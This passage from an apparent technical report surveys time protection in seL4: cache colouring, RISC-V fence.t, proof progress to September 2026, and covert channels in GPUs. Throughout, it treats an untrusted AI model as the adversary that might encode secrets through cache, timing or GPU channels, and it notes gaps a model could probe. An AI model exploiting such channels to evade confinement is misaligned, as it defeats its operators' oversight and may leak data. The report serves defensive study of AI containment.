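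The chain of jumps takes up nearly all of the 30 microseconds on x86, because the processor mispredicts every jump. Ge and colleagues estimate that a proper instruction for flushing the L1 instruction cache would cut the time to clear both L1 caches to about 1 microsecond.

Most of the slowdown in the Splash-2 programs comes from the smaller cache, so it depends heavily on the program. On the Arm processor, most programs slowed by less than 1% with half the cache, but a ray-tracing program that uses a lot of cache slowed by 6.5% with half the cache and 2.5% with three-quarters of it.

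Colouring can make a program faster if its neighbour uses the cache aggressively. In the preprint, Ge and colleagues ran some of the programs beside an attacker that constantly probed the caches. The ray-tracing program then ran 2 to 6% faster with time protection than without it, because the attacker could no longer push the program's data out of the cache.

These averages may understate the slowdown for an AI agent. Splash-2 dates from 1995, and each program ran in a single thread. An agent that compiles large projects or runs a web browser might need more cache and lose more speed. Heiser (2025), in *seL4 Research at TS@UNSW*, adds that the evaluation did not include the slowdown from giving up large pages. Programs that use a lot of memory often rely on these to speed up address translation, but a page big enough to contain every colour can't belong to only one domain.

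### One domain at a time

None of these figures include the largest overhead, which comes from leaving cores idle. To confine a program that is trying to leak information, Ge and colleagues assume that only one domain runs at a time. The machine can either use a single core or give all its cores to each domain in turn. The researchers call this clearly restrictive but the best anyone could do on the hardware of the time. If the model's domain is running a single-threaded program on a four-core processor, the other three cores must stay idle.

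Domains on different cores can signal to each other through their shared connections to memory, which hold no state that the kernel could divide or reset. To prevent this, the kernel would have to give each domain a fixed share of the capacity, and no mainstream processor allowed that. Intel had introduced limits on how much memory traffic a core can generate, but they are only approximate, so Ge and colleagues judged them insufficient to stop a covert channel.

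The restriction also applies inside a core. Hyperthreading lets many processors run two programs on one core at the same time, and the programs compete for almost all of the core's resources. Ge and colleagues regard timing channels between them as inherent, so an operator must either turn hyperthreading off or let only programs from the same domain run on a core at the same time.

Ge and colleagues allow domains to run side by side in a public cloud, but there they try to stop only side channels. In one test, a spy program on another core watched the last-level cache while a victim decrypted a file, and the pattern of cache use revealed the victim's secret key. With colouring, the spy could no longer see any of the victim's activity. An operator who runs a different domain on every core can therefore protect a careless program from its neighbours, but can't stop a model from deliberately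 signalling to them.

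## What processors must provide for the guarantee to hold

A kernel can reset a processor's hidden state only if the processor provides a way to do so. The leak that time protection left in the Haswell's L2 cache probably came from prefetchers, whose state the kernel had no instruction to clear. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, looked for gaps of this kind on four processors and found at least one on each.

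### Leaks that no instruction could close

The four processors were three Intel designs, Sandy Bridge (2011), Haswell (2013) and Skylake (2015), and an Arm chip from 2015, the Kirin 620. The researchers turned off the data prefetcher and used every reset the processor offered whenever it switched between the sender and the receiver. This closed the channel through the L1 data cache on all four. The L1 instruction cache still leaked on Sandy Bridge, Haswell and the Arm chip, as did the branch target buffer on Haswell and Skylake. The branch history buffer still leaked on all four, so the receiver could tell a 0 from a 1 by timing a branch.

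Intel's response to Spectre showed that processor makers can do better. Intel issued microcode with new controls for isolating branch predictions, then withdrew it because it made some machines reboot. That first version closed most of the remaining leaks on Haswell and Skylake, and its replacement closed all of them. This is consistent with the later Haswell tests, in which a full flush closed the branch predictor channels. But Intel did not claim that the controls clear the predictor, so a kernel developer would have only the researchers' measurements to rely on. The kernel still had to empty every cache at once. On Sandy Bridge, emptying and refilling the caches took up to 12 milliseconds, longer than a 10-millisecond time slice.

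According to Sison, none of the x86 or Arm processors in Ge's tests could wait in hardware until a fixed time. The kernel can instead check the clock in a loop, which worked in the tests.

The improvised flush that Ge and colleagues used on x86 fills a cache with other data. It is less satisfactory because proving that it works requires an exact model of how the cache chooses what to replace. Sison considers asking a manufacturer for such a model far more intrusive than asking for a flush instruction. The method can also fail. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* reports a test on CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core with pseudo-random cache replacement. Filling the L1 data cache reduced the leak only from 1,629 to 1,165 millibits per use, and each switch took about 40,000 cycles.

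The chips Ge tested are now old. In July 2026 Sison still judged that modern hardware largely lacks at least some of the necessary features, but that judgement relies heavily on Ge's tests, so it is weak evidence about the processors that Intel, AMD and Arm sell today.

Some commercial designs offer part of what is missing. Sethu describes MPAM, which Arm introduced in version 8.4 of its architecture. It labels each memory request with the program or virtual machine it came from, and on many Arm chips the operating system can use the labels to divide the last-level cache. MPAM can also limit a program's memory traffic. But chip designers decide which components use the labels, so the protection varies from chip to chip. Intel has a comparable feature for dividing the last-level cache. Neither feature resets the state inside a core.

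### The contract, clause by clause

An instruction set is a contract between hardware and software. Because this contract leaves out timing, a processor can meet its specification in full and still leak. Ge and colleagues therefore propose an addition to it, which they call the augmented instruction set, with five clauses:

1. The operating system can either divide or reset every piece of hidden state that domains share. The two methods must not interfere with each other. If an ordinary program could empty the entire last-level cache, for example, it would disturb the other domains' portions, so only the kernel may have such an instruction.
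2. If programs can use a part at the same time, it must be divisible, and the division must be either fixed or under the operating system's control. If the hardware moved the boundary in response to demand, a sender could signal by changing its demand.
3. If the processor looks up a piece of state by virtual address alone, programs must not be able to use it at the same time, and the kernel must be able to reset it, since it cannot divide such state itself.
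4. The maker must document exactly how to divide or reset each part. Every reset must take a constant time or have a stated maximum, because the kernel needs that maximum to choose a safe amount of padding.
5. The maker must state whether a reset clears information derived from data, from instructions, or from the addresses of either. A broad answer is acceptable, such as one reset for everything inside the core.

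The contract requires little disclosure. A processor maker would have to publish the longest time a flush can take, but not the cache's replacement policy or the branch predictor's layout. The details could change from one processor generation to the next, because only a small part of the kernel depends on them.

The connections between cores and memory don't fit these clauses well, because dividing their capacity would probably slow the machine considerably. Ge and colleagues suggest it might be enough to accept the covert channel these connections create and stop speculative reads from having any effect outside the core. That could keep Spectre attacks from using the channel, but a model that already holds a secret could still send it with ordinary reads.

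*ISA Support for Hardware Resource Partitioning in RISC-V* (Wistoff, Balas and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to the whole chip. Every shared resource would consist of one or more units, and the operating system would assign each unit to a domain and flush it before giving it to another. RISC-V already had a draft interface for reserving shares of caches and memory traffic, but it was meant to guarantee performance, which is a weaker goal. One requirement Wistoff and colleagues add is that a domain must never get a fast response from data in another domain's unit, since the speed would reveal that the data was there.

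### An instruction that clears the core

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers can add to it without a manufacturer's permission. A team from ETH Zurich and the University of New South Wales added an instruction called fence.t to the RISC-V core CVA6. The kernel runs fence.t at every domain switch. The instruction clears the core's hidden state and then waits until a fixed time has passed since the last timer interrupt.

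The team's first version cleared the L1 caches, the TLBs and the branch predictors. A small leak remained, partly because it had not cleared minor circuits such as the pseudo-random number generator used to choose which cache entry to replace. The second version cleared those circuits too, but a leak came back in some runs, depending on the hardware's initial state. Simulation showed that the signal to clear reached different components at slightly different times, so a component that had not yet cleared could pass information to one that already had.

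The third version reverses the approach. The designers list only the state that programs need to keep, such as the registers, and the instruction clears everything else. It works in six steps:

1. The core saves the address of the next instruction.
2. It writes any modified data in the L1 cache back to slower memory.
3. It waits for outstanding memory requests to finish.
4. It overwrites the cache's memory arrays, which have no reset of their own.
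5. It clears all other hidden state at once, holding the signal for 16 cycles so that it reaches every component.
6. It continues from the saved address.

This method clears a component by default if the designer forgets about it, whereas the earlier versions would have left it open as a channel.

The table gives the leakage in millibits per use for a version of CVA6 whose L1 data cache passes every write straight to slower memory. As before, the number in brackets is the 95% bound for a channel with no leak.

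| Part of the core | No defence | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 1,629 | 10.7 (1.6) | 248.4 (10.0) | 21.9 (27.8) |
| L1 instruction cache | 1,891 | 9.5 (1.4) | 33.4 (42.0) | 42.0 (42.5) |
| Data TLB | 378 | 1.7 (4.4) | 4.8 (5.7) | 4.3 (7.9) |
| Branch target buffer | 3,611 | 54.8 (134.4) | 84.2 (156.5) | 137.6 (161.7) |
| Branch history table | 3,933 | 137.4 (160.5) | 161.0 (160.0) | 0 (0) |

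No result for the third version is above its bound. The team also tested a CVA6 that keeps modified data in its L1 cache, and one of its five results was slightly above the bound, at 13.5 against 13.4. One such result is unsurprising in ten tests with a 95% bound.

The measurements alone don't fully support the team's conclusion that the third version closes all the channels. The bound for the branch target buffer is so high that a leak of a tenth of a bit per use could go undetected. At 500 rounds per second, that would be 50 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about five seconds. The design is a better reason for confidence, because it leaves very little state in which a signal could survive.

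Without the wait, the duration of fence.t leaked almost 8 bits per switch, close to the most the sender could encode in that test. The slowest switch took about 21,755 cycles, so the team set the wait to 22,000, after which the duration no longer depended on the sender.

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* puts the added time at under 21,000 cycles per switch. That is 2.1% of the time on a 1 GHz processor with 1,000 switches per second, and would be about 0.2% with 100. With the write-through cache in the table, the slowdown is only 0.3% at 1,000 switches per second. The changes increase the core's area by 0.4%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.13%, which matches the size of the instruction's controller alone.)

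CVA6 runs instructions in order, unlike the fast processors in servers. *Hardware Support for Time Protection* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the instruction to OpenC910, an out-of-order core. OpenC910 is the open-source version of the T-Head C910, one of the RISC-V chips found vulnerable to Spectre. The leak through its L1 data cache fell from 4,283 to 64.3 millibits, below a bound of 71.0. The Splash-2 programs slowed by 1.0% on average, compared with 0.7% on CVA6. So out-of-order execution does not seem to be an obstacle in itself, although current server cores are far more complex than OpenC910.

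### A cache with movable boundaries

Cache colouring is especially limited on Cheshire, a small system built around CVA6. The version Sethu used has a 128 KiB last-level cache with only four colours.

The Cheshire developers have built a replacement cache that the kernel can divide into portions of different sizes. The kernel can assign any range of memory to a portion, even one smaller than a page, and flush one portion without flushing the rest. Two domains could then exchange data through their own small portion, which the kernel would flush at every switch, with no need to copy the data or reserve a colour for it.

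Selective flushing would also help with the data that all copies of the kernel share. Ge and colleagues loaded that data into the cache in advance, but Sison's group has found this method infeasible to verify. For now, seL4 on Cheshire keeps the data in a part of the cache converted into ordinary memory. This closes the channel but takes up an eighth of the cache.

The new cache is less mature than fence.t. Wistoff and colleagues had a hardware prototype in October 2024 but were still evaluating it. An earlier poster by Wistoff, Balas and colleagues (2024), also titled *ISA Support for Hardware Resource Partitioning in RISC-V*, reported only that preliminary results suggested low hardware overhead and little slowdown. In November 2025, Sethu wrote that seL4's time protection did not yet use the cache. The cache's portions overlap with colours, so the developers would have to replace colouring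 altogether.

According to Sison, Cheshire with fence.t and this cache has all the features that were missing from x86 and Arm. But Cheshire is a research platform, and Sethu's copy ran at 50 MHz. Such features are more likely to appear in commercial chips if they become part of a standard.

RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has a task group for this purpose. Its *Timing Fences Task Group TG Charter* lists a small extension of perhaps one or two instructions, a prototype core, tests for common covert channels and a formal model. The group was discussing a draft in February 2025 (RISC-V International, *2025-02-11 Ordinary Meeting Notes*, 2025). In January 2026 it was looking for candidates for chair and vice-chair (RISC-V International, *RISC-V Tech Journal*).

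### Contracts for speculation

Resetting the core at every domain switch does not protect against a kernel that leaks during the model's own turn. The task group acknowledged in its February 2025 notes that dealing with Spectre will sometimes require a flush in the mode the kernel runs in. Researchers are also trying to specify exactly what a processor may reveal while it speculates, so that programmers know which code needs protection.

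Such a contract defines a list of observations for every run of a program. The list typically contains the direction of each branch and the address of each memory access. Let $s$ and $t$ be two starting states that differ only in a secret. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program $p$,

$$\text{List}(p,s) = \text{List}(p,t) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{Seen}(p,s) = \text{Seen}(p,t),$$

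where Seen is everything an attacker could observe on the actual hardware, including timing. If the secret makes no difference to the list, it must make no difference to the attacker.

Suppose a trusted program holds a key and refuses requests for records above 16. A strict contract lists only what the program does on its correct path. When the model asks for record 1,000, the program refuses, and the list is the same whatever the key is. The processor must therefore reveal nothing about the key, and a processor vulnerable to Spectre v1 breaks this contract.

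A looser contract also lists the memory accesses that follow a wrong prediction. If one of those addresses depends on the key, the lists differ for different keys, and the contract allows the processor to leak the key. The programmer then knows that the check needs a barrier. The looser contract lets the processor run further ahead than the strict one does, which allows more speed but makes software harder to secure.

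Without a contract, programmers depend on behaviour that nobody has promised. In a Linux mailing-list discussion, Gerlach (2026), in *[PATCH] riscv, bpf*, proposed one of the makeshift barriers for RISC-V, the fence.i instruction. It stops Spectre v1 on the C910, C920 and P550 only because it happens to make them finish all earlier work before continuing. Gerlach accepted that the instruction set does not guarantee this, but argued that Linux could not wait for a standard because vulnerable chips were already in use.

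Speculation contracts protect carefully written programs, such as a kernel that handles other domains' secrets, but they do little to confine a model that already holds a secret. Even the strict contract lets the processor reveal which addresses a program reads, and a model can choose addresses that encode the secret. Confinement therefore depends on dividing and resetting the hardware between domains.

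### Checking a design against its contract

Engineers describe a processor in a hardware language before manufacture, and software can check that description. To check a speculation contract, the software can compare two copies of the design that run the same program with different secrets, searching for a case in which the two lists match but the observable behaviour differs. If a complete search finds no such case, it proves that the design satisfies the contract, at least for runs of the length it covered. Large designs are difficult to check because each additional bit of storage doubles the number of conceivable states.

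AutoCC uses formal verification to look for covert channels between programs that take turns. It generates statements of noninterference for a hardware design, and a formal verifier looks for ways to violate them. Wistoff and colleagues report that it found three violations in CVA6, which they fixed. CVA6 is a modest core of about 1.2 million gate equivalents (a standard measure of circuit size), and its source code is public. Outsiders can't check most commercial processors this way because the makers keep their designs secret.

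Ge and colleagues' seL4 research group has not finished checking its own instruction, fence.t, either. The group lists formal verification of fence.t as a future task for PlanV, a company in Munich. Until PlanV completes it, a proof about the kernel would depend on a hardware mechanism that has passed tests and some formal checks but has no full proof.

### The chip that comes back from the factory

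Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, set out what a kernel proof would have to assume about the processor. The processor must provide enough ways to divide and reset hidden state, and these must work correctly and cover all the state that affects timing. A contract can state these conditions, and formal checking may eventually show that a design meets them, but neither can show that a particular chip matches the design.

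Software turns the processor's design into a physical layout, and a factory makes the chip from that layout. A mistake or a deliberate change at either stage could leave one storage cell out of the reset. The processor would still compute every result correctly, so a test that checks only for wrong results would miss the fault. Microcode can also change a processor's behaviour after it leaves the factory, and Wikner showed that this risk is real by finding faulty Intel microcode that left old predictions in place after a flush.

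Measuring the finished chip can catch some of these faults. Wistoff and colleagues have sent a design with fence.t and the partitionable cache for manufacture on an Intel production process, and they say their approach also works in silicon. An operator could run similar tests on each machine before trusting it with a model. These tests can miss a channel, so the operator would still have to trust the companies that made the chip.

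## How far the proof of time protection has got

No one has finished proving that seL4 prevents timing channels. Researchers have proved that time protection works in a general model of an operating system, and they have worked out what they would need to prove about a particular kernel to apply that result to it. In September 2026 they were still proving this about seL4, even for the simplest policy, under which no domain may communicate with any other.

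### Turning a question about time into one about state

The makers of modern processors don't publish enough detail for anyone to calculate exactly how long a program will take, which makes a proof about timing seem impossible at first. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) note in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that seL4's own developers initially considered such a proof infeasible.

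Heiser, Klein and Murray proposed a way round this in 2019, which doesn't require anyone to know the times. Let $m$ be the ordinary state that a step of a program depends on, such as its registers and memory, and let $h$ be the hidden state that can affect its speed. The step then takes

$$\text{time} = f(m, h)$$

for some function $f$. Nobody needs to know what $f$ is, as long as it is fixed, so that the same $m$ and $h$ always give the same time. If a receiver's task takes 300 cycles in one run and 600 in another, then $m$ or $h$ must have differed between the runs. The existing seL4 proof already shows that the model's secret makes no difference to the receiver's $m$. What remains is to show that it makes no difference to the part of $h$ that affects the receiver. That is a question about which state each domain can change, and the seL4 team already knows how to prove things of that kind.

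### The 2023 definition and proof

In 2023, Sison, Buckley and colleagues defined this idea precisely and proved that a general model of an operating system satisfies the definition (*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*).

The model contains very little detail about the processor. It treats everything inside the core as a single piece of flushable state, which the kernel resets at every domain switch. It treats everything else, mainly the larger caches, as partitionable state, which the kernel divides between domains. For each memory address, the model records only whether something has affected the associated hidden state. The clock is also part of the state, represented as a number that only the running domain can read.

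The proof compares two runs that differ only in the model's secret. The table shows what happens to the hidden state during one switch from the model to the receiver.

| Moment | Core's hidden state, and cached data that all domains' kernels share | Model's part of the large cache | Receiver's part of the large cache | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the model's turn | same | same | same | same |
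| End of the model's turn | may differ | may differ | same | may differ |
| After the flushes | same | may differ | same | may differ |
| After the padding | same | may differ | same | same |

When the receiver starts, everything that can affect its speed is the same in both runs. The secret may still have left traces in the model's part of the large cache, but they can't affect the receiver.

The last row depends on the length of the padding. Let $T_0$ be the time at which the timer should interrupt the model. The receiver starts at

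$$T_0 + w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + w_3,$$

where $w_0$ is the longest that handling another interrupt can delay the timer's, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the longest times that the two flushes can take, and $w_3$ is the longest time that the rest of the switch can take. Every term is a constant, so the model can't affect the sum.

The definition of noninterference also had to change. In the original seL4 proof, once the policy allows domain $r$ to send to domain $d$, anything that $r$ can see may affect $d$. That becomes far too generous when the state includes caches. A model with permission to send text to a filter would also have permission to signal to it through the cache. Sison and colleagues therefore require

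$$s \sim_d t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{\text{sched}} t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{r \to d} t \;\Longrightarrow\; s' \sim_d t',$$

where $s \sim_{r \to d} t$ means that the two states match in the particular data that $r$ may send to $d$. For the filter, that would be the text of the message and nothing else. If $r$ may send nothing to $d$, the condition holds for any two states, so nothing that $r$ does may affect $d$.

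The states $s'$ and $t'$ are the next ones that $d$ can observe, so the length of a step depends on which domain is observing. If the model computes for a while and then sends the filter a message, the filter can observe that a message has arrived, but not how many steps the model took to write it. To a third domain that gets no message, the model's entire turn is a single step.

The proof takes about 7,900 lines of Isabelle, including some 2,100 adapted from earlier work. It applies to any operating system whose designer can show that each system call sends only what the policy allows, that the hardware's flushing and partitioning work, and that the worst-case times are correct. To check that these requirements can be met, Sison and colleagues applied the result to a toy system with two calls, one for broadcasting a message and one for subscribing to it. They believed that seL4 with time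 protection could also meet the requirements, but didn't prove it.

### The addresses that the kernel touches

The hardest entry in the table to justify is the receiver's part of the cache at the end of the model's turn. The processor stops the model's own code from using the receiver's memory, but nothing stops the kernel from using it. If a system call from the model made the kernel read an object in the receiver's memory, that read could change the receiver's part of the cache. Someone therefore has to prove which addresses the kernel uses on the model's behalf.

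Proving the exact sequence of accesses is out of the question. Compilers and processors both reorder them, and the state of a cache also depends on replacement rules that manufacturers keep to themselves. Buckley and colleagues therefore replace the sequence with a set, the touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might use. The set can safely be too big. If the kernel reads one field of an object, for example, the set includes the whole object. What matters is that it stays inside the running domain's share of memory. If $T$ is the set and $P_r$ is the physical memory that belongs to the running domain $r$, the kernel must maintain

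$$\{\,\text{physical address of } a : a \in T\,\} \subseteq P_r.$$

The proof then covers every possible sequence of reads, writes and flushes within the set, so it doesn't matter which one the processor performs. It requires the choice of sequence to depend only on hidden state that the running domain can already observe. Otherwise the order of the receiver's own accesses could depend on the model's secret.

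Using a set also deals with a problem that the original seL4 proof solved differently. Refinement can turn a harmless open choice in a specification into a leak, so Murray and colleagues removed every choice that programs could observe. This is impossible for a processor whose behaviour is deliberately unspecified, but the choice can stay open if every sequence in the set is safe.

Buckley and colleagues put the hidden state in a separate model attached to seL4's existing model, because adding it directly would have affected every proof. The separate model tracks how programs change the hidden state, but not how a receiver might react to what it observes. The researchers argue that this is enough, since a receiver can't learn a secret from state that doesn't contain it.

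Their main theorem, proved in Isabelle, is that any kernel protects confidentiality in the hidden state if it protects confidentiality in its ordinary state, touches only addresses within the running domain's share, and switches domains correctly. They did not prove that seL4 meets these conditions.

The attempt still improved the kernel by showing that seL4 could flush earlier in the switch and didn't need to copy the kernel's stack at each switch. The team then used a RISC-V processor to repeat the test for leaks through a shared kernel. With one kernel for both domains, an estimated 9.6 millibits leaked per use, compared with at most 0.1 expected if there were no leak. With separate kernels, the estimate fell to 0.1. This agrees with the theory, but the test covered only one channel on one processor.

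### More than 685 broken proofs

The project stopped when its Australian funding ran out. Ge and colleagues' research group restarted it in January 2025 with money from the Cyberagentur, a German government agency for cybersecurity research.

The original plan was for seL4's specification to keep a running record of touched addresses. The record would exist only in the proof, not in the real kernel, and every access to a kernel object would add to it. This turned out to be very disruptive because many existing proofs rely on certain operations changing nothing, and those proofs failed once reading an object also updated the record (Liang, 2025, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*).

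At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Sison reported more than 685 breakages in the proofs, not counting those the team had already repaired. About 245 were in the proofs of the kernel's basic invariants, 94 in the access-control proofs and 346 in the information-flow proofs. There would also have been an unknown number at the lower levels, closer to the C code.

The plan also had a deeper problem. The result carries over from the specification to the code only if every address the code accesses is in the specification's record. But the specification doesn't determine how the kernel lays out its objects in memory, so the more detailed levels use addresses that are missing from that record.

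The team now uses a fixed set for each domain instead of a running record. Because the set never changes, reading an object still changes nothing, and the old proofs remain valid. The central claim is that references to kernel objects never point outside this set. This is an invariant, meaning that every kernel operation must preserve it, and it comes from Nair's *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs* (2025).

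At the C level, Liang adds a check to each memory access in the formal version of the code. The check fails if the address lies outside the running domain's share of memory, and the task is to prove that no check can fail. Liang proved this for a small part of the kernel, mainly the code that looks up a capability. The proof assumes a function that maps each address to the domain that owns it, and deriving that function from the system's actual capabilities is a separate problem. The proof also assumes that the C code accesses the same objects in the same order as a more abstract version of the kernel written in Haskell. Liang argues that the method will extend to the whole kernel, but nobody has done this yet.

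The table shows how far Sison reported each part of the plan had got.

| Part of the plan | Policy | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove time protection for the abstract specification | total isolation | in progress |
| Extend the refinement proof to touched addresses | total isolation | method tried on a small part of the kernel |
| Prove time protection for the C code | total isolation | not finished |
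| Build communication between domains | one-way links | software versions tested; a version with hardware support in progress |
| Verify that communication | one-way links | still to come |

For total isolation, the remaining work looks more like writing proofs than finding new ideas, since the definition, the conditional theorem and a method for each level all exist. It is still a lot of work, because seL4's proofs run to well over a million lines. The current methods may also prove unworkable at scale, as the previous one did when the team tried it.

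### Why a one-way link can leak backwards

Total isolation is the simplest policy to prove because any influence between domains counts as a leak. It would suit a cloud provider whose customers have no reason to communicate, but not a model that has to receive tasks, even one that never has to send anything back.

A data diode is a link that lets information flow in one direction only. The natural way to build one in seL4 is with a page of memory that the receiver can write and the model can only read. Murray and colleagues used this layout to illustrate their theorem, and it is safe for storage channels. Sison shows why it isn't safe for timing channels. When the model reads the page, the read can push other data out of the large cache. The receiver later finds some of its accesses slower and can tell that the model has read the page, even though the model has no permission to write anything.

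seL4's notifications, which let one program wake another, have a similar flaw. The original proof shows that a sender gets the same answer whether or not anyone is waiting for the notification. But the kernel has more work to do if someone is waiting, so the call takes longer. Sethu measured this on the Cheshire RISC-V system and found that a full bit per use flowed backwards from the waiting program to the sender. Padding the call wouldn't be enough, according to Buckley and colleagues, because the kernel also leaves different traces in the L1 cache in the two cases.

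Sethu's solution records the notification and delivers it only at the next switch between domains. This reduced the measured backward leak to a ten-thousandth of a bit, small enough to be consistent with no leak. Delivering a notification at the switch took about 2,800 cycles, 27% more than waking a waiting program with an ordinary notification.

For shared memory, Sethu gave each domain its own copy of the page and had either the kernel or a trusted program update the reader's copy at each switch. Each update needs padding so that it always takes as long as the slowest one. The table shows how much longer this makes the switch.

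| Pages copied | Copied by the kernel | Copied by a trusted program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 2 | 68% | 44% |
| 10 | 340% | 195% |
| 20 | 680% | 383% |

Sison's figure of 19–34% per page comes from this, since each page after the first adds about 19% when a trusted program does the copying. The percentages are relative to the time a switch takes, so the slowdown of the whole system depends on how often switches happen. On Sethu's 50 MHz processor, a switch that copied 20 pages through the kernel took about 25 milliseconds, and the timer interval in the leak tests was only 40 milliseconds. Sethu also expects the copying to push the reader's own data out of the cache, but didn't measure how much that slows the reader down.

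A single page can hold a written task of several hundred words. An operator who sends a model short instructions could probably accept the overhead of copying, but copying would be a poor way to give the model a large collection of files.

### Why loading data is not as good as flushing it

Shared memory would have much less overhead if both domains could use the same page and the kernel could reset the page's part of the cache at each switch. Cheshire's ordinary cache has no instruction for resetting only that part. Instead, the kernel can prefetch the page in software, reading all of it at the switch so that the whole page should be in the cache, whatever happened before. Ge and colleagues prefetched the data that all copies of the kernel share.

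A flush is easy to describe in a proof because it sets the state to a fixed value, whatever was there before. Prefetching does not guarantee a fixed value, because when a section of the cache is full, each new piece of data replaces an existing one, which could be one the kernel loaded a moment earlier. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary reads and writes can reliably put a cache into a known state unless its replacement rules are known.

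Sethu then showed that this is a practical problem. Cheshire's cache chooses at random among eight places, so each piece of data the kernel loads into a full section has a one-in-eight chance of pushing out any given piece already there. The model can affect how many sections are full when the loading starts, and so how likely the receiver is to find its data missing. Giving the shared memory its own colour did not stop the first use of the channel from leaking. A test of thousands of rounds showed no leak because averaging in the later rounds hid it. With a larger shared area, the first use carried 118 millibits, against a bound of 2.3, and the leak then faded as the two programs kept using the channel.

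The first test would have seemed to show that the defence worked. The doubt had arisen two years earlier, from the attempt to prove the method correct.

Shared kernel data may need neither method. Buckley and colleagues found that the kernel could split almost all of it between domains, and that it always uses the rest in the same order. For memory that programs share, the team is turning to the selective flush in Cheshire's new partitionable cache. In September 2026, Sison's colleagues were adding padding to that flush. The 2023 definition can already express a one-way link of this kind, so the verification will need new proofs about seL4 but probably not a new definition of security.

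### What a finished theorem would still assume

If the team finished the proof for total isolation down to the C code, the theorem would depend on the processor in a way that seL4's earlier proofs do not. Sison says the time protection proofs rely entirely on the new hardware–software contract.

The theorem would also depend on the worst-case times used to set the padding, and so far those times have come from measurement. Sethu set the limit for copying a page by filling the caches with unhelpful data, timing 20,000 copies and taking the slowest. That is a sensible engineering estimate, but it isn't a proved maximum, and an untrusted model could look for a slower case.

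Speculative execution is a less obvious gap. The hardware model assumes that the processor uses only addresses in the touched set, but a speculating processor can also read addresses that the code never uses. Buckley and colleagues rely on seL4 keeping every domain's kernel objects accessible to the kernel at all times, so a speculative read could reach another domain's objects. On a processor vulnerable to Spectre, the theorem would therefore need a further hardware guarantee about which addresses the processor can touch while speculatively running kernel code.

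At least initially, the proof would extend only down to the C code, and Liang leaves the binary out of scope. Reordering by the compiler should not affect the argument, which covers any order of accesses within the set, but it would still have to be shown that the compiled kernel makes no accesses outside that set.

The model also leaves out parts of the hardware. Sison and colleagues assume that programs affect hidden state only through the memory addresses they use, and that separate devices don't communicate. Buckley and colleagues exclude memory controllers and competition for the connections between cores and memory. The leak that Sethu traced to Cheshire's display hardware shows that such exclusions matter. Cache colouring didn't stop it, and the only real fix was to turn the display hardware off.

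Finally, like seL4's existing confidentiality proof, the theorem would apply only to a single core and would not cover accelerators.

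## Parallel cores, accelerators and physical emissions

The seL4 confidentiality proof applies to a machine with one active core and no devices that access memory on their own. Large models run on very different hardware. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Microsoft Research design for containing untrusted software, estimates that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes more than 40 Nvidia H100 graphics processors (GPUs). Each H100 has 132 compute units that work in parallel, can access the server's main memory directly, and exchanges results with other GPUs over fast links.

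Whether a model can use a GPU's covert channels depends on what the model controls. If it only produces text, the software that runs it determines which instructions the GPU carries out. But an agent that does AI research may write its own GPU programs, and it could use any of them to send information through these channels.

### Signals between programs that run at the same time

Programs on different cores can signal to each other through their shared connection to memory. The kernel cannot close this channel by flushing, because the connection holds no state to flush and the receiver gets the signal while the model is still running, before any switch at which the kernel could act.

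The channel is closed only if the receiver gets the same service whatever the model does. Ge and colleagues suggest either giving each domain a fixed share of the connection's capacity or letting domains take turns using it. Either way, capacity reserved for the model must go unused while the model is idle, because a receiver that could borrow it would learn that the model was idle.

Intel's approximate limits on memory traffic can weaken the signal but not close the channel, because the receiver's speed may still depend slightly on what the model does.

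### Channels inside one GPU

Nvidia offers two main ways for programs to run on one GPU at the same time. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs share the same compute units. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units, memory and part of the L2 cache.

MPS provides little isolation. The H100 channel of 44 megabits per second mentioned earlier works under MPS. It uses the load/store unit, which handles almost every memory instruction in a compute unit. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* reports 20 megabits per second on the older V100, so the channel is faster on the newer H100. In another test on the H100, one program's memory requests made another program's matrix multiplication up to 563 times slower.

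MIG removes this channel, because programs in different instances share no compute units. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) also confirmed that programs in different instances can't push each other's data out of the L2 cache. But researchers keep finding other parts that the instances share.

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) sent data between instances on a commercial cloud through a GPU's shared translation lookaside buffer (TLB). They reached 31 kilobits per second, and more than 25 while the GPU was training a neural network. Nvidia says it has since dealt with this channel on its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

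Gu and colleagues then found a channel on Hopper. It uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have finished. Barriers in one instance slightly slow certain reads in the others, even though the L2 cache is divided among them. The channel also worked on the H200 and on two older GPUs, the A100 and A30.

They measured its capacity as

$$C = R\,(1 - H(e)),$$

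where $R$ is the raw rate, $e$ is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong, and $H(e)$ is the entropy of an error with that probability. The highest capacity was 1.57 kilobits per second. When two other programs on the GPU added interference, it fell to 0.77, so even heavy noise only halved the rate.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a covert channel on Nvidia's GH200, which joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU counts how often programs use each region of main memory, so that the system can move busy data closer. All instances share one pool of counters, so a sender can signal to a receiver by taking over counters that the receiver was using. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and a variant reached 15,500 with about 5%. By the formula above, the faster variant has a capacity of about 11,100 bits per second if the errors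 are random.

PAGE404 also describes a channel of 8,100 bits per second through the GPU's driver, which all instances share. The driver causes the same problem as the shared kernel in Ge's tests, because one program's requests affect how soon the driver handles another's. An operating system with a separate driver for each instance might close this channel, but it couldn't divide the hardware counters.

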